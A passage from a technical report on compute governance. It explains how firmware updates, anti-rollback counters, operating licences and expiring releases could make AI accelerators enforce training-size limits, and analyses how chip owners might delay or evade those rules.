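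1. The chip checks the signatures on the manifest. Until it has done so, the other fields could be anybody's invention.
2. It compares the hardware model, dependencies and security version with its own. These comparisons take almost no time, so they come before the slow work of writing.
3. It marks the spare slot as invalid and writes the new firmware there. The mark comes first so that the start-up code never tries to run half a file.
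4. It computes the hash of the stored copy and compares it with the manifest. Checking only the original would let somebody swap the file between the check and the write.
5. It records the new slot as the one to start from, and restarts.
6. Secure boot checks the firmware again, because somebody with physical access could have altered the storage in the meantime.
7. The new firmware runs on trial while the chip tests it.
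8. The chip commits to the new firmware and raises its anti-rollback counter, which bars the old version.
9. The chip sends a verifier a signed report of what it is now running.

Arm makes the check in step 4 optional for a chip with two firmware slots, because secure boot will catch a bad file later and the old firmware is still in the other slot. The check is required for a chip with one slot, because writing the new firmware overwrites the only working copy.

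The simplest test in step 7 is a watchdog, a timer that restarts the chip if the firmware stops responding. Arm's boot guide also suggests testing the network connection and the update system. The update system is worth testing because firmware that runs well but can't install the next update may be very hard to replace.

The chip has to wait until the new firmware passes its tests before raising the counter. Otherwise, if the new firmware failed, the chip would already have barred the old version and would have no working replacement.

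A power failure is harmless at nearly every point:

| Power fails during | What the chip runs when power returns |
|---|---|
| The first checks | The old firmware, because nothing has changed |
| Writing | The old firmware, and the update starts again |
| Recording the new slot | One complete slot or the other, because the chip keeps two copies of the record and changes them one at a time |
| Restart or tests | The new firmware, still on trial |
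| Commitment | The new firmware, and the chip must raise the counter before its next normal start-up finishes |
| Attestation | The new firmware, and the verifier asks again |

If the new firmware repeatedly fails to start, the start-up code returns to the old slot. If neither slot works, the chip needs a recovery mode, which Arm requires. This mode might load firmware through the server's management controller, a small separate computer that works even when the main processors don't.

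All this assumes that whoever runs the machine wants the update to succeed. In Arm's procedure, the program that accepts the new firmware can run in the server's ordinary operating system, which the owner controls. An owner could install the 500-chip firmware but never accept it, which would keep the counter from rising. The same program can also trigger a return to the old slot during the trial.

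An owner could also make the tests fail. If the chip fell back after three failed starts, an owner who could cause three crashes would get the 1,000-chip limit back.

Governance firmware would therefore have to commit once it passed its tests, without waiting for an instruction from the server. The fallback could be a small recovery program that can install updates but can't run training jobs. This would remove the owner's reason to sabotage the tests, but it would also mean that a faulty update left chips idle until the approvers signed a corrected one and it reached the chips.

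### What Nvidia documents

Nvidia says its V100 data-centre GPU already authenticated its firmware at start-up. The next generations added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke firmware, and defences against deliberately induced faults. The H100 added an on-chip root of trust and measured boot, which records the hashes of firmware as it loads. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), an Nvidia white paper, states that the hardware also blocks any change to loaded firmware until the next reset.

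The Linux kernel documentation page *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes in more detail how Hopper and Blackwell GPUs start up. A dedicated security processor starts first, from read-only memory. The driver, a program on the server, then gives it the location of the next piece of firmware, along with a hash, a public key and a signature. If the signature is valid, the security processor starts that firmware, which checks and loads the main firmware. The page does not explain how the security processor confirms that the supplied key is Nvidia's, but presumably it checks the key against a root key fixed in the chip.

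These GPUs load part of their firmware from the server's memory at every start. The owner updates that part by replacing a file on the server, and can undo the update by putting the old file back, unless the chip rejects it. If governance firmware loaded this way, no installation would be final, because the owner could try to supply a different version at each restart.

Other firmware sits in storage on the GPU tray, the part of the server that holds the GPUs. Before updating an H100 server, the owner has to stop all GPU activity. Nvidia warns that a heavy workload can disrupt the update and leave a component unusable. Updating the GPU and motherboard trays takes about 90 minutes in total, and the network adapters take another 30. According to Nvidia's *About Firmware Updates*, new firmware on the GPU tray takes effect after a cold restart. For the separate root-of-trust chips, somebody also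 has to disconnect the power supplies, by hand or with a remotely controlled power unit, and Nvidia's steps allow five to six minutes for the power to drain. On the GB200, a later and larger system, Nvidia instructs operators to update the components of a tray in a fixed order and power-cycle the trays after each one.

After the restart, the H100 steps use a command called CommitImage to make a "background copy" of the management controller's firmware and the server's start-up firmware. This looks like the commitment stage in Arm's procedure, where the new version replaces a backup, but the steps don't specify what the copy overwrites. They also don't cover what a GPU does if the power fails during a write, or whether it tests new firmware before discarding the old version. Those details would determine how easily an owner could use a failed update to return to old rules.

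### Replacing code while the chip runs

In 2024, Reuel and colleagues asked how to change governance firmware while the chip is running. The protection that Nertney describes on the H100 seems to rule this out, because it blocks all changes to loaded firmware until a reset, including legitimate ones. Arm recognises "live activation", which replaces a component without restarting the whole system, in its update procedure but leaves it outside the specification.

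CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) describes an open design for a root of trust that chipmakers can build into data-centre processors, GPUs and storage drives. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project, though a given Nvidia GPU may not contain Caliptra. The CHIPS Alliance specification for Caliptra's read-only start-up code defines an "update reset" separate from both a cold and a warm reset. The accompanying control unit also has its own path for firmware updates, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK*. After a serious fault, Caliptra's firmware goes through what CHIPS Alliance calls an "impactless reset". The surrounding chip can then try updating that firmware or do a full restart.

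If governance code ran inside such a block, chips could in principle receive new code without interrupting a training run. Caliptra contains no rules about AI, so a designer would still have to solve several problems. The chip must keep the old limit in force during the seconds when neither version is running. The new code must continue the old code's count of links or operations. Otherwise, an owner could reset the count by reinstalling an update. The attestation report must show the new code's hash, because the hash recorded when the chip was switched on would be out of date. There seems to be no public example of governance firmware that does all this.

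### One cluster under two sets of rules

Most clusters don't need live replacement, because operators can pause a training run. A cluster in which only some chips have updated is a harder problem. In the usual training method, every chip completes a step, exchanges results with the others, and waits for all of them before starting the next, so one missing chip stops the whole job.

Suppose a data centre has 8,000 accelerators running eight jobs of 1,000 chips each, the old maximum. If one chip in a job is updated to the 500-chip limit and stops running the job, the other 999 stop too. A job whose chips have different rulesets is therefore bound by the strictest one.

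The owner can get around this by keeping old and new chips apart. Suppose the data centre updates its 8,000 chips in batches of 1,000. After seven batches, 87.5% of the chips are updated and the owner can run fewer oversized jobs, but the last 1,000 chips can still run a job of the old maximum size. Updated chips could require attestation from neighbouring chips and not work with outdated ones, but this wouldn't affect a job that uses only outdated chips.

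The incentives reverse when a rule loosens. If the limit rose from 500 to 1,000, a single outdated chip could keep a job limited to 500, so the owner would hurry to update every chip.

Firmware that only reports has a milder problem. Two versions may count links differently, so the verifier has to know which version produced each report before combining the reports for one job.

The simplest way to avoid a mixture is to stop every chip at once. Training runs save their progress regularly, so a job can resume from the last save. Suppose an update takes two hours, a little more than Nvidia's 90 minutes for the two trays. Suppose also that all the servers update in parallel, as Nvidia (2025) documents for several B200 servers. The data centre's 8,000 chips would then lose 16,000 chip-hours. If this happened every month, the data centre would lose about 0.3% of its capacity, which is tolerable.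 But a faulty update could take all the chips out of service together.

Updating in batches of 1,000 chips limits the damage from a faulty update to one batch. The cluster loses the same 16,000 chip-hours if each batch matches one job. If every batch includes chips from all eight jobs, each job stops eight times, and the loss rises to 128,000 chip-hours. Either way, the owner can keep running jobs under the old rules on chips not yet updated, until the last batch.

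Many changes don't need new code. Lowering the limit from 1,000 to 500 changes one number, which the chip could read from a small signed ruleset file and apply without restarting. Every chip could receive the file days ahead with the same start time, so that no job would run under two limits. A start time, like an expiry date, needs a clock that the owner can't change.

Nvidia's GPUs already separate some settings from code. The Linux kernel documentation calls these settings "knobs", and they include the configuration of NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. Each knob has an active value and a stored value that applies from the next start, so a lasting change needs a restart but no new firmware. The owner controls at least some of these settings, since Nvidia lets the host server switch confidential computing on and off. But the chip would have to require the approvers' signatures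 to change a ruleset.

A new ruleset can't fix a bug in the counting code or express a rule that the code doesn't support. Someone also has to decide how a new limit applies to jobs already running. If chips check the limit only when a job starts, a 1,000-chip job could run for months after the limit is lowered. If they check continuously, the job halts when the new limit takes effect and loses its work since the last save. The best compromise is probably to apply the limit at the next save, with a deadline in case the owner never saves.

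### Why releasing in batches leaves some owners under old rules

Chipmakers face the same choice across all their customers. They usually guard against a faulty update by releasing it to a small share of machines, watching for problems, and then releasing it to more. With governance firmware, this delay leaves some owners under the old rules for longer.

If an update reached 1% of chips on the first day, 10% after a week, half after two weeks and all of them after four, a company in the last batch could train on 1,000 chips for four weeks after a rival in the first batch had lost the right to do so. Every owner would therefore want to be in the last batch when an update tightens the rules and in the first when it loosens them.

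The chipmaker could include some of each owner's chips in every batch. This is fairer to owners, but it leaves large owners with many outdated chips. An owner of 100,000 accelerators would still have 50,000 under the old limit between the second and fourth weeks.

A better remedy is to release the code and the ruleset separately. The chipmaker distributes new code in batches over four weeks while the 1,000-chip limit stays in force everywhere. Once the code has proved reliable, the approvers' new ruleset takes effect on every chip on the same day. The ruleset could still contain a mistake, but a change to one number is much easier to test than new firmware.

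A slow rollout doesn't help when the flaw is in the old code. If a bug lets owners evade the limit, they can keep doing so until the update is installed, and the update itself may show them where the bug is. The approvers would then have to accept a higher risk of failures and shorten the schedule to days.

Such schedules also require more control over timing than Nvidia has under its documented procedure. Owners download firmware packages from Nvidia's support portal and install them with Nvidia's update tool. Some have to go through another company first. In *Firmware update on H100 GPU*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, users found that their firmware was too old for confidential computing, and one reported getting the newer version from the system's vendor. Each intermediary can add a delay, which might suit an owner who doesn't want the update.

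### When a regulator should count a chip as updated

The H100 procedure has the owner confirm the update by listing the installed versions, which the tool obtains from the server's management controller. This is good enough for an owner who wants the update. An owner who doesn't might falsify the list, so a regulator needs evidence signed by the accelerator itself. For each chip, it should ask for:

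- An attestation report made after the restart. It should include the regulator's own random number, and the manufacturer must not have revoked the chip's certificate.
- The hash of every piece of firmware that could affect the rule, and a separate hash of the ruleset now in force. Arm's boot guide already requires separate measurements of firmware images and configuration files, even when they arrive in one package.
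- Confirmation that the new firmware is no longer on trial and that the anti-rollback counter bars the old version.
- A signed count of restarts that can only rise.

The restart count matters because a report describes a chip only until its next restart. If the chip still accepted the old firmware, an owner could pass a daily check, restart with the old firmware and its 1,000-chip limit, train for 20 hours, and restart with the new firmware before the next check. The two reports would differ only in the restart count. A higher count wouldn't prove evasion, since servers restart for many innocent reasons, but it would give the regulator a reason to ask what the chip had been running.

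The regulator also needs a list of the chips the owner should have, from sales records or an inspection, to compare with the reports. A chip that does not report should count as not updated, whatever reason the owner gives. In the data centre with 8,000 accelerators, 1,000 chips supposedly awaiting repair would be enough to run one job at the old limit.

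## Stopping a return to older firmware

Secure boot can't keep an owner from going back to the old firmware with the 1,000-chip limit, because that firmware's signature stays valid as long as the chip trusts the key. Some chips have fuses that can disable a key, but this would block every release signed with it.

The chip therefore needs an anti-rollback counter, a stored number that records how far its firmware has advanced and can only increase.

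### The comparison at start-up

Under Arm's rule, after verifying a firmware image, the chip compares the security version in the signed manifest with the counter. If the version is lower than the counter, the chip must not run the image. Otherwise the chip may run it, and if the version is higher, the counter must eventually rise to match.

Suppose the counter is at 7, the 1,000-chip release has security version 7, and the 500-chip release has security version 8. The chip will run either release until the counter reaches 8. It will then reject the 1,000-chip release because that release's version is below the counter.

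The right comparison depends on which version number the chip stores. Petrie and Aarne describe a check that requires a version greater than the stored number, which works if the chip stores the highest version it must refuse. But if a chip running version 8 raised its counter to 8, as Arm prescribes, and then required a version greater than 8, it would reject its own firmware at the next start. Chipmakers applying a common standard would have to agree on one convention.

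Caliptra, the open root-of-trust design, keeps two numbers for each piece of firmware. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* defines them as the security version of the running firmware and the minimum version the chip will accept, which is stored in fuses. If a chip runs version 10 with a minimum of 7, its operator can still go back to versions 7 to 9. Whoever deploys the firmware decides when to commit to a higher minimum. That makes sense on an ordinary server, where the operator may find a fault in the new firmware a week later and need to go back. On a governed accelerator, the operator is the owner, so the approvers would have to set the minimum.

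Nvidia already uses this kind of protection. Its *Rollback Protection* describes a "ratcheting" scheme for Jetson modules, which are small computers rather than data-centre GPUs. The scheme relies on one version number in the software and another in the hardware, typically held in fuses. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024), which proposes adding operating licences to existing accelerators through a firmware update, quotes an Nvidia product brief on the H100. According to the brief, a security device provides rollback protection and checks the firmware in the GPU's read-only memory before the GPU starts. That statement leaves unclear whether the protection also covers the firmware that the driver loads from the server at every start.

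### When the counter should rise

If the counter rises before the new firmware has passed its tests, a faulty release can leave the chip with nothing to run.

A recovery program could get the chip out of this state, but Arm applies the rollback rule to restored images too. A recovery program installed at the factory with security version 1 would fail the rollback check if it shared the main firmware's counter. It therefore needs its own counter, and Arm recommends a separate counter for each image if the hardware has room.

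A typing error could do lasting damage. If somebody entered 80 instead of 8 as the security version, a 64-step counter would jump to its maximum and stay there. The chip would then accept only releases numbered 64 or above, and it could never block any of those. The approvers could guard against this by having the chip refuse large jumps, but a chip that had missed many updates would then need to catch up in stages.

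Arm also allows designs in which a remote command raises the counter. The command must have protection at least as strong as the firmware's signature, must work only once, and must not raise the counter past the newest version on the device. The last condition prevents a mistaken command from leaving the chip with no acceptable firmware. Intel's *Programming Counter Fuses* describes a similar design, in which signed certificates raise the counter and the chip's security manager rejects some increases.

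If the counter rises too late, the owner can choose between the two limits at every restart. Arm requires only that the counter rise "eventually", which suits an owner who wants the new firmware and needs time to test it. An owner who doesn't want it could cut the power each time, just before the chip raises the counter. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, warn counter designers about power cuts timed by an attacker.

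The safest order is for the chip to test the new firmware, raise the counter, read it back to confirm the change, and only then accept training jobs. An owner who cut the power before the counter was raised couldn't train on the new firmware, but could still use the old firmware as if the update had never started. An anti-rollback counter therefore stops owners from reversing a completed update but can't force them to start one.

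Arm lets manufacturers reset the counter after a factory reset, because a counter that no longer matches the signer's numbering can make a device unusable. On a governed accelerator, resetting the counter would let the owner return to older firmware with the old rules. Arm requires the reset mechanism to be at least as secure as the signing of firmware, so a governed chip should either require the approvers' signatures for a reset or not allow resets at all.

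### Where to keep the counter

Fuses make the simplest counter because nobody can clear them by running software. But they can't count in ordinary binary, because going from 1 (01) to 2 (10) would mean clearing a fuse. The chip instead burns one more fuse at each step and counts the burned ones. Microchip, a maker of control chips, documents a counter with 255 fuses that the hardware translates into an 8-bit number. Rewritable memory would need only eight bits to hold that number.

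The designer therefore has to decide before manufacture how many steps the chip will need. Arm requires each counter for the most trusted firmware to support at least 64 values. Caliptra has a 128-bit fuse field for its firmware's security version, according to CHIPS Alliance. For accelerators already on sale, Petrie guesses that perhaps tens or hundreds of fuse bits are unused. Five components with 64 fuses each would need 320, which might not fit. Arm also allows a single counter to protect a file that lists the version numbers of several components, which uses fewer fuses.

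Caliptra also has a one-bit fuse that turns off the version check. An owner who could burn it could disable the check permanently, so the manufacturer of a governed chip would have to prevent this before sale, and the chip would have to report the fuse's state in its attestation.

Rewritable memory can hold a much larger counter. A 32-bit counter has more than four billion values, but the owner must not be able to change it. Ordinary flash memory outside the accelerator is a poor choice, because somebody could copy its contents while the counter is at 7 and write them back after it has increased. Signing the stored number wouldn't help, since the old copy has a valid signature too.

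Arm accepts counters stored in protected on-chip memory that only trusted start-up code can write, or in a separate security chip, provided that the two chips are cryptographically paired so that nobody can substitute a security chip with a lower count. Another option is to keep a table of counters in ordinary memory, authenticate it with a key unique to the chip, and tie it to one counter on the chip. The on-chip counter has to rise whenever the table changes, so if it consists of fuses, components can share them but each update still uses some up.

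Flash memory also wears out and is slow to write. O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping a fast-changing count in working memory and copying it to flash about once an hour, with a capacitor to power a final save if the electricity fails. A count of arithmetic operations would need something like this, but a count of rule changes probably wouldn't unless the rules changed every few minutes.

Chipmakers can drop support for such counters. Intel's SGX once offered them, but they have since been deprecated, according to *Confidential Consortium Framework* (2023), which describes a system for running shared applications in protected environments. The paper lists alternatives, including security chips and groups of protected machines that keep the count for one another. Its own system treats a crashed machine's stored data as possibly out of date and doesn't let the machine simply resume from it.

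Accelerators could get the latest firmware version number from neighbouring chips when they restart. This would catch a single chip going back to old firmware. It wouldn't stop an owner who controlled every chip in the cluster and restarted them all with the old firmware, so at least one participant in this check would have to be outside the owner's control.

That participant could be a server. For chips without suitable memory, Petrie proposes that each chip, at start-up, send a regulator a request containing a random number and wait for a signed authorisation. The same exchange could carry the lowest firmware version now allowed, and the server could raise that minimum any number of times. The owner could still cut the connection, and the chip would then have to halt or carry on without an answer.

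*Rollbaccine* (2025), a report on protecting stored data, distinguishes detecting a rollback from recovering after one. Detection alone keeps the system from running on old data, but the attack still causes a loss of service. This is less of a drawback than usual for governance firmware, because an owner who loads old firmware causes the loss and can end it by installing the current release. But if the counter is on a server, an outage there could also halt chips whose owners have done nothing wrong.

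| Counter | Capacity | Main cost | How an owner might defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuses | One step per fuse | Space on the chip for every step | Disturb the comparison at start-up |
| Protected rewritable memory on the chip | Billions of steps, subject to wear | Special memory and access controls | Restore old contents, or disturb the comparison |
| Paired security chip | Billions of steps, subject to wear | An extra component and secure pairing | Substitute another chip if the pairing is weak |
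| Outside server | No practical limit | A connection and a dependable server | Cut the connection, if the chip then keeps running |

Physical attacks remain a problem for any counter that is checked on the owner's premises. The voltage attack on signature checks could also target the version check, and the attacker could then use a genuine old release instead of writing firmware. Arm's guide doesn't cover voltage attacks or laboratory attacks. Petrie expects physical attacks to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of accelerators, which would give some protection against large training runs but not against a determined state with a few hundred chips.

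### How long 64 fuses last

If the chip burns one fuse for each monthly update, 64 fuses last about 5.3 years. The chip might also burn a fuse for each operating licence to prevent reuse, which could exhaust the supply much faster. Weekly licences alone would use up 64 fuses in 14.7 months. Weekly licences and monthly updates together would use them up in one year (52 + 12 = 64).

In the talk *flexHEG*, Davidad (the researcher David Dalrymple) suggests that rules should be updatable "every 10 minutes maybe", so that governments could respond to an AI emergency. If a chip burned a fuse for each change, which he doesn't propose, 64 fuses would last about 10.7 hours at that rate.

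| What uses a fuse | 64 fuses | 128 fuses | 255 fuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly updates | 5.3 years | 10.7 years | 21 years |
| Weekly licences | 14.7 months | 2.5 years | 4.9 years |
| Monthly updates and weekly licences | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
| Rule changes every ten minutes | 10.7 hours | 21.3 hours | 42.5 hours |

For monthly updates, 64 fuses are just about enough, since they would last 5.3 years. If chipmakers release a new generation every two years, and older accelerators stay useful at the frontier for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, a chip bought at launch has a useful life of 4.7 to 5.9 years. Adding fuses wouldn't make the ten-minute schedule practical. Three years of changes at that rate would take 157,680 fuses, whereas a rewritable counter could hold that number in 18 bits.

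An exhausted counter would be easy to miss. Under Arm's rules, the counter stays at its maximum, so the chip keeps working and accepting new releases, but it can't block any of those releases after a later one replaces it.

The approvers should therefore burn a fuse only when the old code would let an owner do something they need to prevent. That includes fixing a bug that lets owners evade or falsify the count of links, but not merely making the same code faster. Trusted Firmware-M's *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot*, which documents start-up software for small processors, similarly requires the developer to raise the security counter when a release fixes a security flaw.

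An update that loosens the rules needn't use up a fuse either, because an owner who keeps the stricter rules harms nobody else. An update that tightens them must make the chip reject the old ruleset, but this needn't use up a fuse if the code and the ruleset have separate version numbers.

The chip could store the minimum version of the code in fuses and the minimum version of the ruleset in protected rewritable memory. If the approvers barred old code four times a year because of serious flaws, 64 fuses would last 16 years. The ruleset could change every week without using up fuses. For example, lowering the limit from 1,000 chips to 500 might move the ruleset from version 31 to 32 and leave the code at version 8.

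The code and ruleset version numbers still have to refer to each other. A ruleset's manifest should specify the oldest code that can apply it, because older code might ignore a kind of rule it didn't recognise. Each code release should also specify the oldest ruleset it will accept. Suppose code version 9 accepts nothing older than ruleset 40, and the approvers have since approved ruleset 45. An owner who reset the rewritable memory could go back to ruleset 40 but no further. A few fuses a year would thus limit how far the rules could be rolled back if the weaker counter failed.

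A counter compares only version numbers, not what the rules permit. If the approvers banned all large jobs during an emergency under ruleset 46, they couldn't end the ban by letting chips return to ruleset 45. They would have to sign the earlier rules again as version 46 or higher. An approver that wanted to keep the emergency rules could withhold its signature, so any temporary rule needs to include an end date before anybody signs it.

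### Flawed releases that stay usable

Petrie points out that a chip can run any signed release that its counter doesn't block. A single flawed release can therefore stay exploitable indefinitely on chips last updated before it came out.

Suppose version 12 contains a bug that removes the limit on linked chips, and version 13 fixes it. Moving a chip's counter to 13 protects it from the bug, but a chip still at 7 remains vulnerable even if it has never run version 12. Its owner can ignore every update for years, learn about the bug when the approvers publish the fix, and then install version 12 on purpose. Withdrawing the file from the chipmaker's website won't prevent this if somebody has kept a copy.

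An owner who leaves the counter low can choose from every later release. If, for illustration, each release of new code had an independent 2% chance of containing a bug that lets owners evade the rules, the chance of at least one exploitable release in five years of monthly releases would be 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. With four code releases a year, it would be about 33%. This is another reason to put routine changes in rulesets and release new code less often.

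Petrie recommends testing every release thoroughly and, when a flaw appears, issuing a fix that raises the counter. He also wants manufacturers to raise the counter in the factory before they sell new chips, and owners to prove by attestation that they have raised it on old ones. Without the factory step, a new chip could arrive with its counter at zero and accept every flawed release the chipmaker had signed for that model.

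The nearest precedent is Nvidia's 2021 restriction on cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards. Petrie thinks this was probably harder than adding licences, because the restriction had to distinguish mining from other work. An official Nvidia driver reportedly lifted the restriction. If so, owners didn't have to break any cryptography. A driver is software on the host computer, so a firmware counter would have helped only if the card had also checked the driver's version. The approvers of governance firmware should be as careful with internal test builds as with public releases, because a leaked build with a valid signature and the rules switched off would work on every chip that accepted its version number.

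### Waiting until others are bound

Preventing a return to old firmware creates a different problem when several states agree to update. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that quietly delays installing an update until the others have installed it. It is then the only state that can still break the new rules.

Suppose two states have 100,000 accelerators each and agree to the 500-chip limit. The first updates all its chips on Monday. The second reports technical difficulties and asks for another month, during which only its developers can run 1,000-chip jobs. The first state can't respond by returning to the old limit, because its chips' counters have already risen.

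Allowing rollback would give the first state a way to respond, but it would also let the second state attest to the new firmware and then secretly return to the old version. Delayed updating is probably the lesser problem, at least for chips that both states know about, because daily attestation can show that a chip has not updated but would miss a secret rollback between reports.

The two states could limit the advantage from delay by updating in batches. If each updated 10,000 chips and waited for attestation from the other before continuing, neither would ever be more than 10,000 chips ahead. This would take ten rounds, and 10,000 chips would still be enough to run ten jobs at the old limit.

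Both states could also install the new firmware while leaving the old minimum version in force, as Caliptra's two version numbers allow. Once every declared chip had attested to the new version, the approvers would issue a signed command to raise the minimum. One state might still be bound to the new firmware while the other could return to the old, but only for the time needed to deliver the command, rather than the weeks needed for installation. The second state could still withhold the command from its own chips, but the first would see from those chips' attestation reports that their counters hadn't risen.

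Neither procedure works on accelerators that a state hasn't declared. These can keep running the old firmware unless it expires or needs a licence from someone else.

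## Reaching chips on isolated networks and making updates compulsory

Getting AI chips on an isolated network (one with no internet connection) to follow a new rule involves two separate problems. Someone has to carry the update to the chips, and something has to make an unwilling owner install it. A military laboratory might want every security fix but struggle to get the file into the building, while a company with a fast connection could download the 500-chip limit in a minute and never install it.

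### Getting files in and out

Delivery is the easier problem because, as Petrie and Aarne note, a signed update can arrive by any channel. A dishonest courier can lose or delay the file but can't usefully alter it. The site's operators worry instead about what else could travel by the same route.

Removable media, such as USB sticks, can bring malware into an isolated network along with the firmware, because the chip's signature check doesn't protect the server that reads the stick. Somebody could also copy secrets onto the stick before it leaves. Destroying each stick after one use prevents this, provided the staff follow the rule.

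A data diode is a link whose hardware can pass data in only one direction, for example because one end has a light source and the other has only a sensor. Petrie and Aarne suggest it for sites that need frequent deliveries, since data can enter without any risk of other data leaving along the same path. However, the sender never learns whether a file arrived, and a diode pointing inwards can't carry a chip's attestation report out of the site.

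At a staffed transfer point, people check each incoming file on a separate machine before passing it on, and inspect whatever leaves. This is slow, and the staff probably work for the owner, but controlled traffic can flow in both directions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes chip licences as a way to pause AI development worldwide, allows for both physical media and "human-mediated workflows".

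| Method | What can get in | What can get out | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removable media | Signed files, and malware for the machine that reads them | Anything somebody copies onto them | Occasional firmware releases |
| Data diode | Signed files, and malware for the receiving machine | Nothing along that link | Frequent one-way deliveries |
| Staffed transfer point | Files the staff have checked | Files the staff have inspected | Requests and reports from chips |

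### Petrie's licence, step by step

None of these methods forces an owner to install an update. An operating licence can, because the chip stops working unless its owner obtains a new licence. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* explains that permission to operate has to lapse by itself because an "off" signal can't be sent reliably to a chip that is disconnected, shielded and in an unknown place.

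Petrie's 2024 design, called offline licensing, is the most detailed public version for existing chips. Each licence is a small file, signed by the regulator, that contains one chip's ID, a licence ID and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's circuits. Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long the chip has been in use. The design only switches chips on or off, so it requires no information about what they are computing.

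After secure boot, the chip does the following:

1. It looks in its permanent memory for a licence. Ideally it can store several, so that work doesn't stop whenever one runs out.
2. It compares the device ID in the licence with its own. Without this check, one licence could run thousands of chips.
3. It checks that the licence ID is higher than any it has used before. A chip that has used licence 41 will accept 42 but will never accept 41 again.
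4. It checks that the allowance is reasonable, for example that it isn't negative.
5. It checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware. The chipmaker's signature on the firmware stops the owner from substituting another key.
6. It records the licence ID as used, and then adds the allowance to a meter. Because the record comes first, a power cut at the wrong moment costs the owner a licence instead of providing a free one.
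7. It counts the meter down as it runs. At zero it halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports that it needs one and refuses all computation.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at an assumed steady speed of 1.7 GHz (1.7 billion cycles a second) would use them up in about 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days.

Switching the chip off erases the balance left on its meter. A restart at a random moment wastes half a licence on average, or 3.4 days, so a chip that restarts once a month needs about 11% more licences than one that never restarts. Keeping the balance through a restart would require rewritable memory that the owner can't alter.

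The design suits isolated networks. The owner collects the chips' device IDs and sends them to the regulator, by email if necessary. The IDs don't change, so the owner has to send them only once, and later licences can come in through a one-way data diode.

Without access to the chipmakers' internal designs, Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. Ansari's 2026 survey still lists licensing built into hardware as a research priority, and the only form of licensing it classes as deployable today relies on reports. Some commercial products do have hardware licences, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Those products don't usually have to withstand a well-funded owner with physical access.

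### Attaching the new rule to the licence

Petrie's example licence does not mention firmware versions. Petrie and Aarne add a minimum version, which makes the licence a way to force updates.

Suppose a chip runs version 7 of the firmware, with the 1,000-chip limit, and the approvers release version 8, with the 500-chip limit. From that day, the issuer signs only licences that set version 8 as the minimum. When the chip's current licence runs out, the owner has to fetch a new one. The chip compares its firmware version with the new licence's minimum and will not work until version 8 is installed. If the code and the ruleset have separate version numbers, the licence can set a minimum for each. The update program has to keep running while the chip is halted so that the owner can install the new version.

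CNAS proposes a hardened security module that would block a chip unless both its firmware and its licence were current. Users would then have "no choice but to update" when a flaw appeared.

Licences can be enforced only on chips whose firmware checks for them, so owners of accelerators already sold would have to install the first licensing firmware voluntarily or under legal pressure. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment for future export applications, but neither incentive would persuade smugglers.

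### The freeze attack

An owner could also try to keep the chip from detecting that version 8 exists. The Update Framework calls this an indefinite freeze attack, in which the attacker keeps presenting files the machine has already seen so that it doesn't detect newer ones. The attacker usually sits between a willing user and an update server, but with governance firmware the attacker is the owner, who controls everything the chip receives. On an isolated network, the owner can carry out the attack by doing nothing, because a chip that receives no message can't detect whether a new version has been released.

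No protocol can prevent someone from blocking updates. *tuf spec*, an early draft of The Update Framework's specification, states that anyone who can intercept a machine's communications can always stop its updates, and aims only to make the failure noticeable. This is useful on a laptop, where the user can act on a warning. A warning achieves nothing if the owner is the one blocking the updates, so a governed chip has to stop working when it no longer receives them.

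Moran's early draft of an internet standard for firmware manifests describes a related attack on a device that has long been offline. The attacker gives the device firmware that is newer than its own but still out of date, such as a release with a known flaw.

A licence that names a minimum firmware version defeats both attacks because the owner can't give the chip permission to run without also giving it the new version requirement. This works only for new licences, and an owner may still have some old ones.

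### Metered and dated licences

Suppose an owner has four licences, each metered for 90 days of operation and each requiring firmware version 7 or later. One has just started and the other three are unused. If the approvers now release version 8, the owner can ignore it for 4 × 90 = 360 days of operation, which is almost two years if the chips run only half the time. The issuer can't cancel the unused licences, because an isolated chip would never receive the cancellation.

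To prevent stockpiling, Petrie proposes requiring attestation that earlier licences have been used before issuing more. If the owner could never hold more than one spare, the 360 days would fall to 180. But the attestation has to leave the site, so the scheme would lose the advantage of one-way delivery. Petrie and Aarne note that an owner could also save up usage time by secretly leaving a chip idle, and suggest that usage reports might help.

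A dated licence expires on a calendar date whether or not the owner has used it. If every licence ends 90 days after the issuer signs it, storing three more gives the owner no extra time. The issuer also has to avoid signing licences for future periods, because four licences for consecutive quarters, delivered together to save trips to a remote site, would bring back a delay of about a year.

Chandra and colleagues describe a licence with both a usage budget and an expiry date, which the chip enforces without contacting anyone. The licence might expire after 10^15 cycles or on 31 March, whichever came first. The budget would limit how much work the chip could do, and the date would limit how long the owner could avoid a new rule.

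### Firmware that expires

An update lifetime puts the expiry date in the firmware instead of in a licence. Aarne and Petrie would let each release specify its own lifetime. The earliest releases might last one month, so the approvers could replace faulty code quickly. Later releases could have longer lifetimes once the firmware had proved stable, or shorter ones if AI developed so quickly that the rules needed frequent changes.

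The approvers have to set the expiry date when they sign the release. If the three months started at installation, an owner could reinstall the same release on day 89 and get another three months.

One public update file serves every chip, which suits a secret site. The owner doesn't have to send out a list of device IDs, so nobody learns from the updates how many accelerators are in the building, and a data diode can handle all the traffic. But a smuggler can download the same file, and an update lifetime can exclude only old firmware versions. Licences can exclude particular chips, so a government worried about stolen accelerators would need them, perhaps in addition to lifetimes.

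### Telling the time without a network

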